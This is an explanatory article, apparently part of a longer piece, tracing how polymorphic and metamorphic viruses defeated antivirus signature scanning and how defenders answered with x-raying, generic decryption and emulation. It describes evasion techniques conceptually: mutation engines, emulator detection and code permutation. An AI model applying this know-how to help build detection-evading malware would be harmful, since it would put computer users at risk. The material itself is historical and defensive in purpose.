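# How automated variation defeated signature and keyword detection, from polymorphic viruses to paraphrase

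## What a fixed pattern detects, and what it assumes

Signature detection recognises harmful content by a fixed pattern, called a signature, that earlier examples share. The signature is usually a short run of bytes or a number computed from a whole file. Antivirus programs have worked this way since the late 1980s. Network filters that stop worms, lists of forbidden web domains and word filters on message boards apply the same idea to other material. The method is fast, needs little computing power and seldom flags anything innocent. But an adversary has always been able to evade it by altering the part that the signature covers without spoiling what the content does.

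Content altered in this way is called a variant. It works like the original but looks different to the detector. While people made variants by hand, defenders could more or less keep up by writing a new signature for each one. From about 1990, programs began making them, first for computer viruses and later for worms, domain names and reworded text. How much this harms defenders depends on whether the variants still share an invariant, a feature that every working variant must have.

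### How analysts make a signature

The first viruses that infected program files attached identical copies of themselves to programs. An analyst who received a sample looked for a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to the virus and present in every infection. The analyst then added this sequence to the antivirus program, which searched each executable file on the computer from end to end (Nachenberg, 1997, *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution*).

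The analyst has to pick a sequence that stays the same in every copy of the virus and doesn't turn up in ordinary software, where it would cause false positives (harmless files wrongly flagged). *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, an IBM patent by Kephart first filed in 1993, sets out a procedure for this. A technician lets the virus infect decoy programs on an isolated machine, lines up the resulting samples and strikes out every byte that varies. In a simplified example, if three samples read `K7 BLUE HERON 41`, `Q2 BLUE HERON 88` and `M9 BLUE HERON 03`, only `BLUE HERON` remains. Kephart then discards stretches that hold data, such as text and numerical constants, because people trying to evade a scanner tend to edit those, and keeps only the machine instructions.

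Signatures are short, about 12 to 36 bytes according to Kephart. *Fighting Computer Viruses*, by Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, puts the typical signature at 16 to 30 bytes, out of the several thousand in a complete virus. Checking for a fragment is faster than checking for the whole virus, and it can also catch more viruses, because virus writers reuse each other's code. A single 20-byte signature from a reused passage could match dozens of distinct viruses.

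Wildcards let a signature match a little more variation. The open-source scanner ClamAV stores its patterns in hexadecimal, with two characters for each byte, so "Tuesday" becomes `54 75 65 73 64 61 79`. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* defines `??` as any single byte and `*` as any number of bytes. The pattern `54 ?? 65 73 64 61 79` therefore matches both "Tuesday" and "Toesday". Wildcards help when an analyst knows which bytes will vary and the rest stay the same. Bontchev (1992), in *Possible Virus Attacks Against Integrity Programs and How to Prevent Them*, already found a growing number of viruses that no string could detect, even with wildcards.

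A hash signature, by contrast, covers the whole file, which a hash function condenses into a short number. In practice, two different files never share the same number. ClamAV's *File hash signatures* describes this as the easiest kind of signature to create but restricts it to malware that never changes, because changing one byte anywhere in the file breaks the match. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023) puts false positives at "effectively nil" for a suitable hash function, but notes that an attacker can escape detection just by recompiling the program.

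Hashes are commonly kept in a blocklist, a list of forbidden items that the detector matches exactly. Other blocklists hold domain names, network addresses or words. Paine ranks such entries by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Hashes are the easiest, addresses and domains are somewhat harder, and the attacker's tools and working methods are the hardest. But the entries that are harder to change also match more innocent activity. Paine argues for using the easily changed entries anyway, because an attacker may not bother to change them and one entry protects everybody who shares the list. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs a domain filter for public bodies on this principle, which blocked more than 160 million of 602 billion look-ups in 2021.

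### Looking only where a virus is likely to be

Searching whole files for hundreds of signatures was very slow on the personal computers of the 1980s, some of which ran at 4.77 megahertz. Scanner developers noticed that nearly all viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the file they infected. According to Nachenberg, a scanner could catch the great majority of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program.

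Entry-point scanning narrowed the search again. The entry point is the place in a program where the computer starts executing it, and almost every file virus either put itself there or put a jump there that led to its own code, because this guaranteed that the virus would run first. The scanner exploits the habit in four steps:

1. Note the location of the program's entry point and call it E.
2. Read the instruction at E.
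3. If that instruction is a jump, set E to the place it leads to and return to step 2.
4. Search the bytes at E for signatures.

Nachenberg illustrates this with a notepad of instructions for sending a fax. On the clean pad, line 1 tells the reader to insert the document. The virus replaces line 1 with "Skip to step 6" and writes its own instructions from line 6 onwards, along with a copy of the original line 1 so that the fax still gets sent. A scanner that follows the jump starts searching at line 6 and ignores the lines between. ClamAV has a later form of this technique, which lets a signature's author tie the signature to a position counted from the entry point.

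A scanner that checks only the code where execution begins is fast, but it assumes that the virus is located there as well as that it contains the signature. If a virus took control of its host somewhere in the middle, the scanner would miss it even if the full signature were present.

### The condition that a pattern has to meet

Call the harmful item *x* and the pattern *s*. Let *A* be the set of all changes that the adversary is able to make to *x* and that leave it working. Each change *a* in *A* yields a variant *a*(*x*). The pattern catches everything this adversary can produce if and only if

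*s* occurs in *a*(*x*), for every *a* in *A*.

*s* therefore has to be an invariant with respect to *A*. A useful signature must also be rare in harmless files, which a defender can test because those files already exist. The defender can't test invariance in the same way, because it depends on variants that nobody has made yet. Comparing samples, as Kephart's procedure does, shows only that *s* has survived the changes made so far, and Kephart acknowledges that the comparison may miss some of the possible variation.

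A harmless example shows how much depends on *A*. Suppose the content is "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon", its function is to get the reader to the meeting at the right time, and a word filter blocks any text containing "Tuesday".

| Text | Still works? | Word filter | Hash of the original sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is on Tuesday at noon. | Yes | Match | Match |
| Come to the meeting at noon on Tuesday. | Yes | Match | No match |
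| The meeting is at noon on the day after Monday. | Yes | No match | No match |

How well a filter for the word "Tuesday" works depends on what the writer can change. It will always catch someone who can only rearrange the sentence around the word, but someone who can describe the day without naming it needs just one such description to get past. Adding "the day after Monday" to the list catches that variant and leaves "two days before Thursday". Every working version must let the reader work out which day is meant, so the versions do share an invariant, but it is their meaning, and a filter that compares letters can't detect it.

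Defenders can enlarge the list, or loosen the match so that a few characters may differ. Both measures cover more of *A* but produce more false positives. Adversaries can enlarge *A* itself, most effectively with a mutation engine, a program that generates variants automatically. Even before such engines were common, it was easy to change a virus enough to evade one particular scanner. Amateurs were producing variants for that purpose, so Bontchev thought scanners were partly to blame for the number in circulation.

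### How often a pattern matches by accident

A defender who wants to satisfy the condition on *A* has a reason to choose a short pattern, because a short pattern gives the adversary less to disturb. The limit on shortness comes from accidental matches, and for random data the calculation is simple. A byte has 256 possible values, so a given pattern of *n* fixed bytes matches at any one position with probability 1/256^*n*. In *L* random bytes, with *L* much larger than *n*, the expected number of accidental matches is about

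*L* / 256^*n*.

Wildcard bytes match anything and don't count towards *n*.

An 18-gigabyte disk of random bytes should contain a given 4-byte pattern about 4.2 times (18,000,000,000 / 4,294,967,296), and the chance that the pattern occurs at least once is above 98 percent. Spinellis, a computer scientist at the Athens University of Economics and Business, expected a disk of that size full of MP3 music to contain any 4-byte pattern one might look for. Compressed music is a reasonable approximation of random bytes. For a 10-byte pattern, the expected number of occurrences falls to about 1.5 × 10^-14, so for practical purposes it would never occur by chance.

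Accidental matches add up across a scanner's many signatures. With 10,000 signatures, the same disk would produce about 42,000 false matches if each signature were four bytes long, fewer than one at six bytes, and about one per hundred thousand such disks at eight bytes.

A 16-byte signature is far longer than this formula requires, but the extra length is justified because the bytes in programs are far from random. Compilers emit the same instruction sequences repeatedly, and unrelated programs contain the same library routines, so a particular 10-byte string may appear in thousands of harmless files. Scanner makers learned this when some viruses began to encrypt their bodies, leaving only a small routine to search for, often not much more than 10 to 15 distinct bytes. Nachenberg reports that false identifications became more likely as signatures shrank, even though the formula gives strings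 of this length practically no chance of an accidental match.

Kephart therefore replaces the formula's assumptions with measurements. His method counts how often short byte strings, with a maximum length of typically three to eight bytes, occur in a large collection of legitimate programs. It estimates the frequency of a longer string from the overlapping shorter ones inside it. Then it ranks every candidate signature by its estimated chance of appearing in normal software and keeps the least likely. To set the cut-off, Kephart splits the collection into three parts. He draws thousands of trial strings from one part, estimates their frequency from another, and checks how many of the supposedly rare strings appear in the third. He looks for a cut-off at which far fewer than 1 percent do, and adds a safety margin of a factor of 10 to 100. Kephart and colleagues say tests suggested that IBM's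 automatic method causes fewer false alarms than signatures chosen by human experts. They were judging their own product, but the claim is plausible because no expert can remember what thousands of ordinary programs contain.

The problem persisted on later machines. Griffin, Schneider and colleagues, who built the automatic signature generator Hancock at Symantec, also needed a statistical model of legitimate software, as well as techniques for recognising library code so that they didn't mistake it for part of the malware.

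### Why scanners prevailed over their rivals

Two other kinds of antivirus program competed with scanners, and neither needed signatures. A behaviour blocker, or monitor, stays in memory and intervenes when a program does something typical of viruses, such as modifying another program. An integrity checker records a checksum of every program on the machine and raises an alarm when one changes. In 1992 Bontchev judged that scanners had "exhausted themselves". He considered integrity checkers the strongest defense available and expected their use to grow. About a decade later, Spinellis still described scanning as the most common method.

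False alarms explain much of this. A virus has to modify a program to infect it, but legitimate upgrades modify programs too, and the patent *Heuristic detection of computer viruses* calls integrity checkers "extremely susceptible" to false positives for that reason. A user who updates thirty programs a year and meets a virus once in five years would get 150 false alarms from a flawless integrity checker for each real one. Behaviour blockers had the same trouble, since ordinary programs also use the functions that viruses use, and Bontchev feared that people who got used to the warnings would allow a real virus to run. Worse, personal computers of the time did not protect one program's memory from another, so a virus that was already running could disable the blocker or bypass it.

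Scanners also did things customers wanted that rival products could not do. A scanner could examine a new program before anyone ran it, whereas an integrity checker had to start from a machine known to be clean, reported an infection only after it had happened, and could not assess a program that had just arrived on a diskette. A scanner also named the virus, which told the user what damage to expect and which files to repair. Bontchev writes that a scanner's author could often add a signature quickly, without understanding the virus in detail, but given everything else an update involved, he doubts that more than a few producers could keep up with as many as 100 new viruses a month.

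Scanners could lag a little behind new viruses and still be useful. Kephart and colleagues had collected reports since 1990 from several hundred thousand PCs at IBM's corporate customers. Only about 5 percent of known viruses ever appeared there, and the ten most common accounted for two thirds of the incidents. A successful new virus typically took months or years to become established, because it spread when people exchanged diskettes and files by hand. Most of the time, a scanner was checking for copies of an old virus that nobody was altering any more, and for those the set *A* was very nearly empty. The figures probably make scanners look somewhat better than they were, since a virus that no product recognised was unlikely to be counted.

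Signature scanning is still in use, and its lists have kept growing. ClamAV (2025) announced in November that its signature set had grown "without bound" since 2002, that the cost of distributing it was rising, and that some servers no longer had the resources to scan with it. Cisco Talos, the security group behind the scanner, identified older signatures that had long stopped matching anything in its data feeds. Retiring them in December cut the main database from 163 MB to 85 MiB and the daily one from 62 MB to 22 MiB (ClamAV, 2025). Talos has promised to restore retired signatures if attackers start using the old malware again.

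## Polymorphic viruses, and scanners that made them decrypt themselves

String scanning worked as long as a virus put the same bytes into every file it infected. Virus writers began varying those bytes by encrypting the virus. An encrypted virus consists of a scrambled body, which contains the code for everything the virus does, and a short decryption routine, or decryptor. The decryptor runs first, unscrambles the body in memory and passes control to it. When the virus infects another program, it scrambles a copy of the body, usually with a new key, and attaches it with the decryptor.

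Nachenberg illustrates this with his notepad of fax instructions. Line 1 still tells the reader to skip to line 6, but line 6 now says to shift each letter back by one, starting at line 7. Below it, the words `VIRUS instructions` appear as `WJSVT jotusvdujpot`. On the next infected pad, line 6 says to shift back by two, and the same words appear as `XKTWU kpuvtwevkqpu`. Anyone who follows line 6 recovers identical instructions from both pads. A scanner that compares letters finds no match from line 7 down, so a signature taken from the body of one pad won't detect the other. But line 6 is the same on both pads except for the number.

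*Hunting For Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) describes Cascade as one of the first DOS viruses to work this way. The virus combined each byte of its body with two changing values, one of which depended on the length of the infected program, so its body looked different in programs of different lengths (Konstantinou, 2008, *Metamorphic Virus*). Every copy still began with the same decryptor, and scanner makers took their signatures from it.

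This restored detection, but not everything else that users had come to expect from a scanner. Quite different viruses could share a decryptor, so the scanner couldn't always identify which one it had found. It also couldn't repair the file, which required the few bytes of the host program that the virus had displaced and stored. Skulason, who wrote the scanner F-PROT, points out in *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses* that these bytes usually lie inside the encrypted part of the virus.

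### Decryptors that change

Once scanners relied on the decryptor, virus writers began to vary that too. The simplest way is for the virus to carry several decryptors and pick one for each infection. Such a virus is called oligomorphic. Whale (1990) had a few dozen decryptors. It was so large and clumsy that it mostly crashed the computer, and a couple of dozen search strings were enough to detect it, according to Dr. Solomon Software's history *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*.

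Win95/Memorial, a later virus for Windows 95, could build 96 decryptor patterns. A scanner could have stored a string for each, but Ször and Ferrie considered that impractical for a single virus, and most products decrypted the body instead. Some of the products they tested still failed to detect every form of Memorial. An analyst had to study the virus's decryptor generator very closely to learn what it could produce, and a collection of samples might easily lack some of the patterns.

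A polymorphic virus has a mutation engine that writes a new decryptor for each infection, along with a matching routine to encrypt the body, so there is no list of decryptors to complete. On the notepad, line 6 might now read "Take the text below and replace every letter with the one before it". On the next pad it might read "Sharpen a pencil. From line 7 on, move each letter two places towards A". Sharpening the pencil doesn't affect the result, but it changes the text that a scanner checks. The engine assembles routines that all do the same job rather than changing instructions at random, which would nearly always make the program crash.

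Mark Washburn wrote the first polymorphic virus, 1260, by modifying an older one called Vienna. His engine could reorder the working instructions and put useless ones between them. According to Dr. Solomon Software, the longest usable search string was two bytes for his first few viruses and one byte for a successor, V2P6. Konstantinou gives three bytes for 1260. The difference hardly matters, because even a three-byte pattern turns up by chance about once in every 17 million random bytes.

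Many scanner makers had no way to detect Washburn's viruses. They had been copying their search strings from the newsletter *Virus Bulletin*, from IBM's scanner or from competitors' products, and these viruses had no string to copy. Detecting them meant writing a procedure that checked whether the bytes at the start of a file could be one of the possible decryptors. Two years later many products still couldn't detect these viruses, and those that could raised more false alarms than before.

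Washburn published his source code, but other virus writers adopted his idea rather than his code. A Bulgarian who called himself Dark Avenger made the idea much easier to use. His Mutation Engine, or MtE, reached antivirus researchers in January 1992, according to Dr. Solomon Software's *1992 Michelangelo*, though Konstantinou dates it to 1991. It was a ready-made module that came with a simple sample virus and instructions for joining the two. Users still had to know how to write a virus in assembly language, but they didn't need to understand how the engine worked. The decryptors it generated had only one byte in common, and the position of that byte varied.

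Dr. Solomon Software counts only "a dozen or two" MtE viruses, far fewer than researchers expected. It explains that virus writers soon realised that a scanner able to detect one MtE virus would detect nearly all of them. The engine's output had recognisable patterns, whichever virus used it. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) reported in May that Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, had succeeded by looking for the engine instead of the virus.

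Polymorphic viruses remained a minority, making up about 5 percent of more than 8,000 known viruses according to Nachenberg (1996), *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, a white paper for the antivirus company Symantec. Symantec's researchers had found only 20 of them spreading among users by mid-1996, up from 16 a year earlier. But two, One Half and Natas, were among the 20 most common viruses of any kind in a survey that year, so scanner makers could not ignore polymorphic viruses.

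Windows gave defenders some respite, because virus writers had to learn how to infect a new kind of program before they could disguise their viruses. The first viruses with fully polymorphic engines for 32-bit Windows, Win95/Marburg and Win95/HPS, appeared in 1998. Marburg's engine split the decryptor into small routines, varied their order and filled the gaps with random instructions.

HPS built a new decryptor only after the computer restarted, which Konstantinou says made it hard for vendors to measure how well their scanners detected it. An analyst could let the virus infect a hundred decoy files in one session and get the same decryptor in all of them. Comparing those samples, as Kephart's procedure does, would yield a signature that looked reliable but failed on the next machine. Skulason calls such viruses slow polymorphic and warns that antivirus producers can mistake them for simple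 encrypted viruses.

### What a small miss rate leads to

Bontchev, of the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, generated nearly 9,500 infected files with MtE and tested scanners on them. He posted the results to VIRUS-L Digest (June 1992), an edited mailing list on computer viruses.

| Program | Infected files missed | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15 | 744 | 7.9% |
| Virex 2.3 | 664 | 7.0% |
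| F-Prot 2.03a | 13 | 0.14% |
| SCAN 89-B | 4 | 0.04% |
| FindVirus 4.19 | 1 | 0.01% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital Dispatch's MtE detector | 0 | 0% |

The virus definitions used in FindVirus's two tests were less than three weeks apart, which shows how fast a vendor could improve. Dr. Solomon Software, which made FindVirus, says the better companies first shipped a detector that found 90 to 99 percent of MtE infections, then one that found them all.

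A bulletin circulating under the name of McAfee Associates, which made SCAN, claimed that missing four files amounted to 99.95 percent effectiveness. McAfee told Bontchev that it hadn't issued the bulletin, but he still objected to the claim. He wrote that a scanner that recognises 90 percent of all known viruses might be acceptable, but that for any one virus "the arithmetic is boolean", meaning that the scanner either detects it in all its forms or doesn't detect it. By that standard, only the last two programs in the table passed.

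Ször and Ferrie, who recall miss rates in these tests of occasionally as much as 10 percent, explain why such a rate could be disastrous. Suppose a machine has 100 infected programs. The scanner finds 90, and the owner replaces those from clean backups. The 10 that it missed are still infected, and when the owner runs them they infect the restored programs again, each time with a new decryptor. The next scan finds about 81 of these 90 and misses 9 more, so 19 infected programs now escape detection. If every restored program becomes infected again between scans, and each new infection has a one-in-ten chance of escaping, the share of programs with an undetectable infection after *k* scans is

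1 − 0.9^*k*.

This reaches 65 percent after ten scans and passes 90 percent after 22. The number of infections the scanner reports keeps falling, from 90 to 81 to 73, which looks like progress. Eventually every program on the machine is infected and the scanner reports none of them.

Virus Bulletin's September editorial (1992) described a more relaxed camp that considered a detection rate of 99 percent, or even less, adequate. In their view, a handful of reported infections was reason enough to delete every program on the machine and reinstall from clean originals, so it didn't matter which files the scanner had missed. That is correct if people delete everything, but an owner who replaces only the files on the scanner's list gets the result that Ször and Ferrie describe.

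The size of the miss rate also matters more than Bontchev's rule implies. At SCAN's rate, a machine with 100 infected programs has about a 4 percent chance of still having at least one after the first clean-up. At FindVirus 4.15's rate, it is almost certain to. That difference matters a lot to a single owner. Bontchev's strictness makes more sense for the whole population of computers, where 4 percent of infected machines would be enough for the virus to spread again.

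It is also hard to prove that a scanner misses nothing. Skulason, Virus Bulletin's technical editor, had F-PROT scan slightly more than a million MtE samples overnight. A program generated them in batches of 255, and the scanner deleted each file it recognised, leaving none. Virus Bulletin acknowledged that this result made a miss very unlikely but did not prove that F-PROT would always detect MtE. If the samples were representative, a million detections without a miss are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a miss rate of about three in a million. For an engine with a billion equally likely outputs, that rate would leave 3,000 forms undetected.

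Bontchev said in November that tests could only show a scanner to be unreliable. In reply, Stolz (1992), in *Re: SCAN 95b doesn't find MtE in EXE files*, outlined how one could prove a scanner reliable. An analyst would reconstruct the engine's algorithm from a sample, work out every decryptor it can produce, and then design a detector and prove that it covers them all. Stolz expected the second step to be the hardest because no established method existed for it. Digital Dispatch's detector came closest to this approach among the programs in the table. Its author told Bontchev that he had fully analysed the engine and based the detection on what it could generate. This was possible because a polymorphic virus carries its engine with it, so anyone who has a sample also has the program that makes the variants. Defenders usually can't tell which features will stay constant in variants nobody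 has made yet, but here they can find out by analysing the engine.

### X-raying and hand-written detectors

A scanner had two ways to detect a polymorphic virus without running it. It could try to undo the encryption or recognise the decryptor in all its forms.

Scanners can undo the encryption with a method called x-raying. The scanner knows from an earlier sample what part of the decrypted body looks like, and it checks whether a simple operation could have turned that part into what the file contains. For example, suppose it expects `VIRUS` and finds `XKTWU`. Each letter has moved two places forward in the alphabet. If the letters were random, the chance that the last four would all show the same shift as the first would be about one in 457,000, so the scanner can safely conclude that the key is two and decode the rest.

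Skulason works through a harder case, in which the key changes from byte to byte. Viruses often encrypted with XOR, an operation that flips certain bits of a byte and restores them when applied again with the same key. XORing a known byte with its encrypted form therefore reveals the key for that byte. For eight bytes in a row, Skulason gets these keys, in hexadecimal:

`A0 A7 AE B5 BC C3 CA D1`

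Each is 7 more than the one before, so the virus must have started with `A0` and added 7 at every step. The scanner can now decrypt everything that follows without examining the decryptor.

Nachenberg describes x-raying as a second check that a scanner ran after matching a suspiciously short decryptor signature. It often succeeded because most encrypted viruses used very simple ciphers. According to Konstantinou, it also helps when a virus buries its decryptor deep inside the host program, but it is slow if the scanner doesn't know where the virus body starts and has to try many positions. A virus writer could defeat x-raying quite easily by applying three or more operations to each byte or by encrypting the body several times. Skulason thought that probably only two products had ever used x-raying, and that both had mostly given it up.

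Antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program for each of the more complex engines. One method, developed for MtE, assumes at first that the file is infected and checks the supposed decryptor instruction by instruction. If the scanner finds an instruction that MtE could not have put there, it rules out MtE. If it reaches the end of the decryptor without finding one, it reports an infection. The method depends on knowing what the engine never does, so it would fail against an engine that used every possible instruction. It would also fail if the engine concealed where the decryptor ended.

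Scanner makers could easily overlook part of an engine's behaviour. MtE sometimes left the virus body unencrypted and produced what Bontchev called a zero-key decryptor, which only moved a few constants around. The makers of one scanner announced that it caught every MtE file except those the engine had destroyed. Bontchev replied in VIRUS-L Digest that the engine destroyed nothing. He said the files with zero-key decryptors worked perfectly and could spread the virus, but were difficult to detect because they contained almost no decryptor to recognise.

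Writing a detector by hand also required a trained researcher to analyse the engine thoroughly. The finished program slowed the scanner down, and the work was little help with the next engine. As engines became more varied, innocent programs were more likely to resemble something an engine might produce. Skulason tells of a company that obtained the samples of a polymorphic virus to be used in a magazine-style comparative review. It apparently added search strings for just those files and scored 100 percent. Later examination showed that the product detected only 5 percent of the forms the virus could take.

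### Generic decryption

Around 1995, several antivirus companies began to use the virus's own decryptor against it. Generic decryption runs a suspect program in a simulated computer until any virus in it has decrypted itself, and then searches the result with ordinary signatures. Nachenberg divides such a scanner into three components: an emulator, which imitates the processor and memory in software; a signature scanner; and a control module, which decides how long the simulation continues. They work together as follows:

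1. The scanner loads the suspect program into the simulated memory.
2. The emulator executes the program from its entry point, one instruction after another. The program can't reach the real computer's files, so a virus can do no damage.
3. If the file is infected in the usual way, these instructions soon lead to the decryptor, which writes the decrypted body into the simulated memory.
4. At intervals, the control module calls the signature scanner, which searches those parts of memory that the program has changed.
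5. If a signature matches, the scanner reports the virus by name. Otherwise the control module either lets the program run on or gives up and treats the file as clean.

In the notepad example, this is like having a clerk carry out line 6 in a locked room and then reading what the clerk has written. Both pads now contain `VIRUS instructions`, regardless of whether the rule asked for a shift of one or two, or whether it began with sharpening a pencil.

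Generic decryption works because a processor can't execute scrambled instructions. Any infection that is able to spread must at some point have its body in memory in a form that the processor can run, and in a polymorphic virus that body is the same every time. A signature *s* no longer has to occur in every variant *a*(*x*) as it lies on the disk. Write *E*(*y*) for what the simulated memory contains once the program *y* has run for long enough. The condition then becomes

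*s* occurs in *E*(*a*(*x*)), for every *a* in *A*.

Even with billions of different decryptors, each one must produce the same virus body, or the virus can't run. Emulation is a form of normalisation, which means rewriting content into a standard form before matching, so that variants become identical. The defender doesn't have to know the cipher or understand the mutation engine.

Because the scanner can read the decrypted virus body, it can use a long signature, which brings false alarms back down and identifies the exact strain. It can also recover the host program's displaced bytes and repair the file. Ször and Ferrie note that the scanner may not need the whole body if a long enough stretch of it appears in every generation.

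According to Nachenberg, an analyst could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus to the scanner in minutes or hours rather than days or months. He worked for Symantec, which sold the technique, but competitors agreed that it was powerful. Skulason wrote that it could handle decryptors "of almost any complexity". Most scanners already had an emulator for Windows programs when Marburg and HPS appeared, and by 2001 Ször and Ferrie reported that most people in the field found polymorphic viruses boring.

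### How long to emulate, and what an emulator can't reproduce

The control module has to decide when to stop emulating, because nearly all the files a scanner examines are clean, and a clean program never decrypts a virus however long it runs. If every file were infected, the module could simply wait for the virus to appear. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes of emulation per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but scanning a machine with 1,000 programs would then take about three and a half days. If the emulator stopped after 15 instructions, a decryptor could outlast it by starting with instructions that do nothing. Nachenberg compares deciding when to stop to Turing's halting problem, which no program can solve in general. In 1997, every product had its own compromise between speed and detection.

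Some decryptors were slow for other reasons. Win32/Crypto didn't store its key, so its decryptor tried possible keys until it found the right one, and an emulator had to follow the whole search. Emulation is much slower than direct execution, and Konstantinou writes that even a partial result could take several minutes when the decryption loop was long.

One remedy was to use a program's behaviour to decide how long to emulate it. An ordinary program generally uses the results of its calculations, whereas a polymorphic decryptor may calculate something only as a disguise and discard the result. A scanner that detected this would emulate the program for longer. According to Nachenberg's white paper, such general rules needed constant adjustment. In its example, rules tuned to 500 viruses miss 10 of them after a change meant to catch 5 new ones. Skulason saw virus writers moving from large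 numbers of do-nothing instructions towards code that looked normal, which gave such rules less to detect.

Symantec's own solution, Striker, kept a separate profile of each known virus and engine. Suppose that virus 1 shows behaviours A, B and C while decrypting, virus 2 shows A, B and D, and virus 3 shows B, D and E. If the program does A, Striker rules out virus 3. If it then does E, no profile fits and emulation stops. Striker can therefore process clean files quickly, and adding a profile doesn't affect the others. But the white paper was promoting the product and contains no test results. The design also loses some of the generality that made the method attractive, because a virus built with an unfamiliar engine may match no profile, in which case the scanner stops before the virus has decrypted its body.

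The emulator also has to imitate the right machine. A virus might use instructions that work on an Intel 80286 processor but fail on the later 80486. An emulator modelled on the 80486 would then produce garbage instead of a working virus. Nachenberg calculates that covering all the major processor types and revisions would mean emulating every program 20 times, which would make the scanner too slow to use. Skulason raises the same problem with the Cyrix 486 SLC. Some products instead let the real processor run the decryptor one step at a time. Skulason considered this dangerous because scanning would activate any virus that escaped this control, and he says, without giving details, that something very similar had happened once.

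A decryptor can also check whether it is running in an emulator. Skulason mentions timing as one possible clue, since simulated instructions take longer than real ones. If the decryptor seems to be in an emulator, it leaves the body encrypted and the scanner finds nothing. This breaks the assumption behind *E*, because the virus now decrypts itself only on the victim's computer.

A virus can evade an emulator without recognising it, by waiting for something the emulator doesn't provide. In his white paper, Nachenberg imagined an infected program in which the virus gains control only after the user presses a certain key, which nobody presses inside a simulated computer. By 2001, Ször and Ferrie had real cases. Some viruses replicated only on certain days, so a laboratory that tested on a Sunday could miss a virus that was active from Monday to Friday. W32/Magistr infected nothing without an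 internet connection. Ször and Ferrie also asked how an emulator should respond when a virus looks up a web address that may or may not exist. They concluded that some viruses would escape any emulated environment, however good.

Defenders had to go back to writing detection programs by hand for such viruses. Nachenberg thought this was practical as long as only a few viruses required it, but he warned that viruses that could resist generic decryption might be no harder to write than the polymorphic viruses already in circulation.

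## Metamorphic viruses, which have no constant body

Generic decryption works because a polymorphic virus has to restore the same body in memory before it can run. A metamorphic virus instead rewrites its entire code for each generation, and the rewritten code runs as it is. Ször and Ferrie point out that a complex metamorphic virus never exposes a constant body that a scanner could capture. Some metamorphic viruses also encrypt themselves, but decrypting them only reveals another variant.

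A metamorphic virus would appear on the notepad of fax instructions in plain English, without any shifted letters. One infected pad might read "Take a new pad and copy these instructions onto it in other words". The next might give the same instructions as "Sharpen a pencil. Find a pad that nobody has used, write on it what you are reading now, and phrase it differently". A clerk who carries out either version in a locked room produces a third wording, so there is never a standard text to search for.

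A signature *s* must still occur in *E*(*a*(*x*)) for every *a* in *A*, but emulation no longer helps, because the simulated memory contains the same rewritten code as the file. If the rewriting is thorough enough, no byte string long enough to be useful occurs in every variant.

To rewrite itself, a virus needs information about what each of its instructions does. Ferrie (2013), in *Read the Transcript*, describes two ways of getting it. The virus can disassemble itself, translating its machine code back into separate instructions, and then discard the useless ones and alter the rest. Or it can carry its own source code and generate each new version from that. Win32/Apparition, the first known 32-bit virus that varied without polymorphic decryptors, carried its source. If it found a compiler on the victim's machine, it inserted and removed useless code and recompiled itself. Ször and Ferrie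 thought the method would be more dangerous on Linux, where a C compiler commonly came with the system.

### What the viruses rewrote

Win95/Regswap, which a virus writer called Vecna created in December 1998, kept the same instructions in each generation but changed which registers they used. Registers are the handful of named storage cells in which a processor does its calculations. Changing a register can alter as little as half a byte of machine code. Virus Bulletin (2006) shows two generations in which the instruction that loads the number 4 into a register reads `BE 04 00 00 00` and `BB 04 00 00 00`. If `?` stands for any half-byte, the pattern `B? 04 00 00 00` matches both. A scanner that supported such wildcards could detect Regswap with an ordinary signature. Other scanners might need new program code, which Ször and Ferrie say could take weeks or months to reach every platform.

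BadBoy, a family of DOS viruses, and Win32/Ghost, discovered in May 2000, rearranged their subroutines, the self-contained blocks that make up a program. With *n* subroutines there are *n*! possible orders, so BadBoy's eight gave 8! = 40,320 and Ghost's ten gave 10! = 3,628,800. Scanners could still find both viruses with search strings because the contents of each subroutine stayed the same, so a string from inside one occurred in every arrangement. The number of variants is a poor guide to how hard a virus is to detect, since Win95/Memorial had only 96 decryptor patterns but was harder to cover with strings.

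Win95/Zperm, which appeared in June 2000, broke up the subroutines themselves. It scattered its instructions and connected them with jumps, each leading to the next instruction to run. With *n* core instructions, Ször and Ferrie put the number of possible generations at *n*! or more. For 100 instructions, *n*! is about 9 × 10^157. Zperm also inserted useless instructions and replaced some instructions with others that had the same effect. Because it never assembled a constant body, no search string could detect it on disk or in memory. But the core instructions always ran in the same order. Virus Bulletin describes how a scanner can follow the jumps and record the other instructions in the order they would run. This undoes any rearrangement, leaving only the useless and substituted instructions for the scanner to handle.

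Zperm's author, known as Zombie, made the engine available to other virus writers. Two of them used it for Win95/Bistro in October 2000 and added blocks of code that could run millions of pointless steps to exhaust an emulator. Bistro also sometimes rewrote up to 480 bytes of the program it infected, so a scanner could not repair that program perfectly. Ször and Ferrie worried that such a virus might also rewrite an older virus or worm it came across, producing undetectable new variants of known viruses without anyone's involvement.

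Analysts could often detect a virus by unusual numbers in its code, but Win32/Evol, from July 2000, changed those too. A later generation might replace a number with a calculation that produced it, as if "dial 1234" became "add 34 to 1200 and dial the result". Wildcard strings built around two of Evol's distinctive numbers detected nothing after the third generation.

Win95/Zmist, which Zombie released in early 2001, hid its code among the host program's own. Earlier viruses generally added a block of code to the host. Zmist took the program apart into its smallest elements, moved some of them aside, inserted its own code in the gaps and corrected all the addresses this had changed. It needed 32 megabytes of memory to do so. It left the program's entry point unchanged, so entry-point scanning would not lead to it. Zmist's position was so random that in some infected programs its code never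 ran. Ször and Ferrie call it one of the most complex binary viruses ever written, and were surprised that none of the rebuilt programs crashed in their tests.

W32/Simile followed in March 2002. Perriot, Ferrie and Ször (2002), in *Striking Similarities*, put its source code at about 14,000 lines, roughly 90 percent of which belonged to the metamorphic engine. The engine produced a new generation in five steps:

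1. It translated the virus into an intermediate form that did not depend on a particular processor.
2. It shrank this form by removing redundant and unused instructions.
3. It rearranged what was left.
4. It expanded the code again with new redundant instructions.
5. It translated the result back into machine code.

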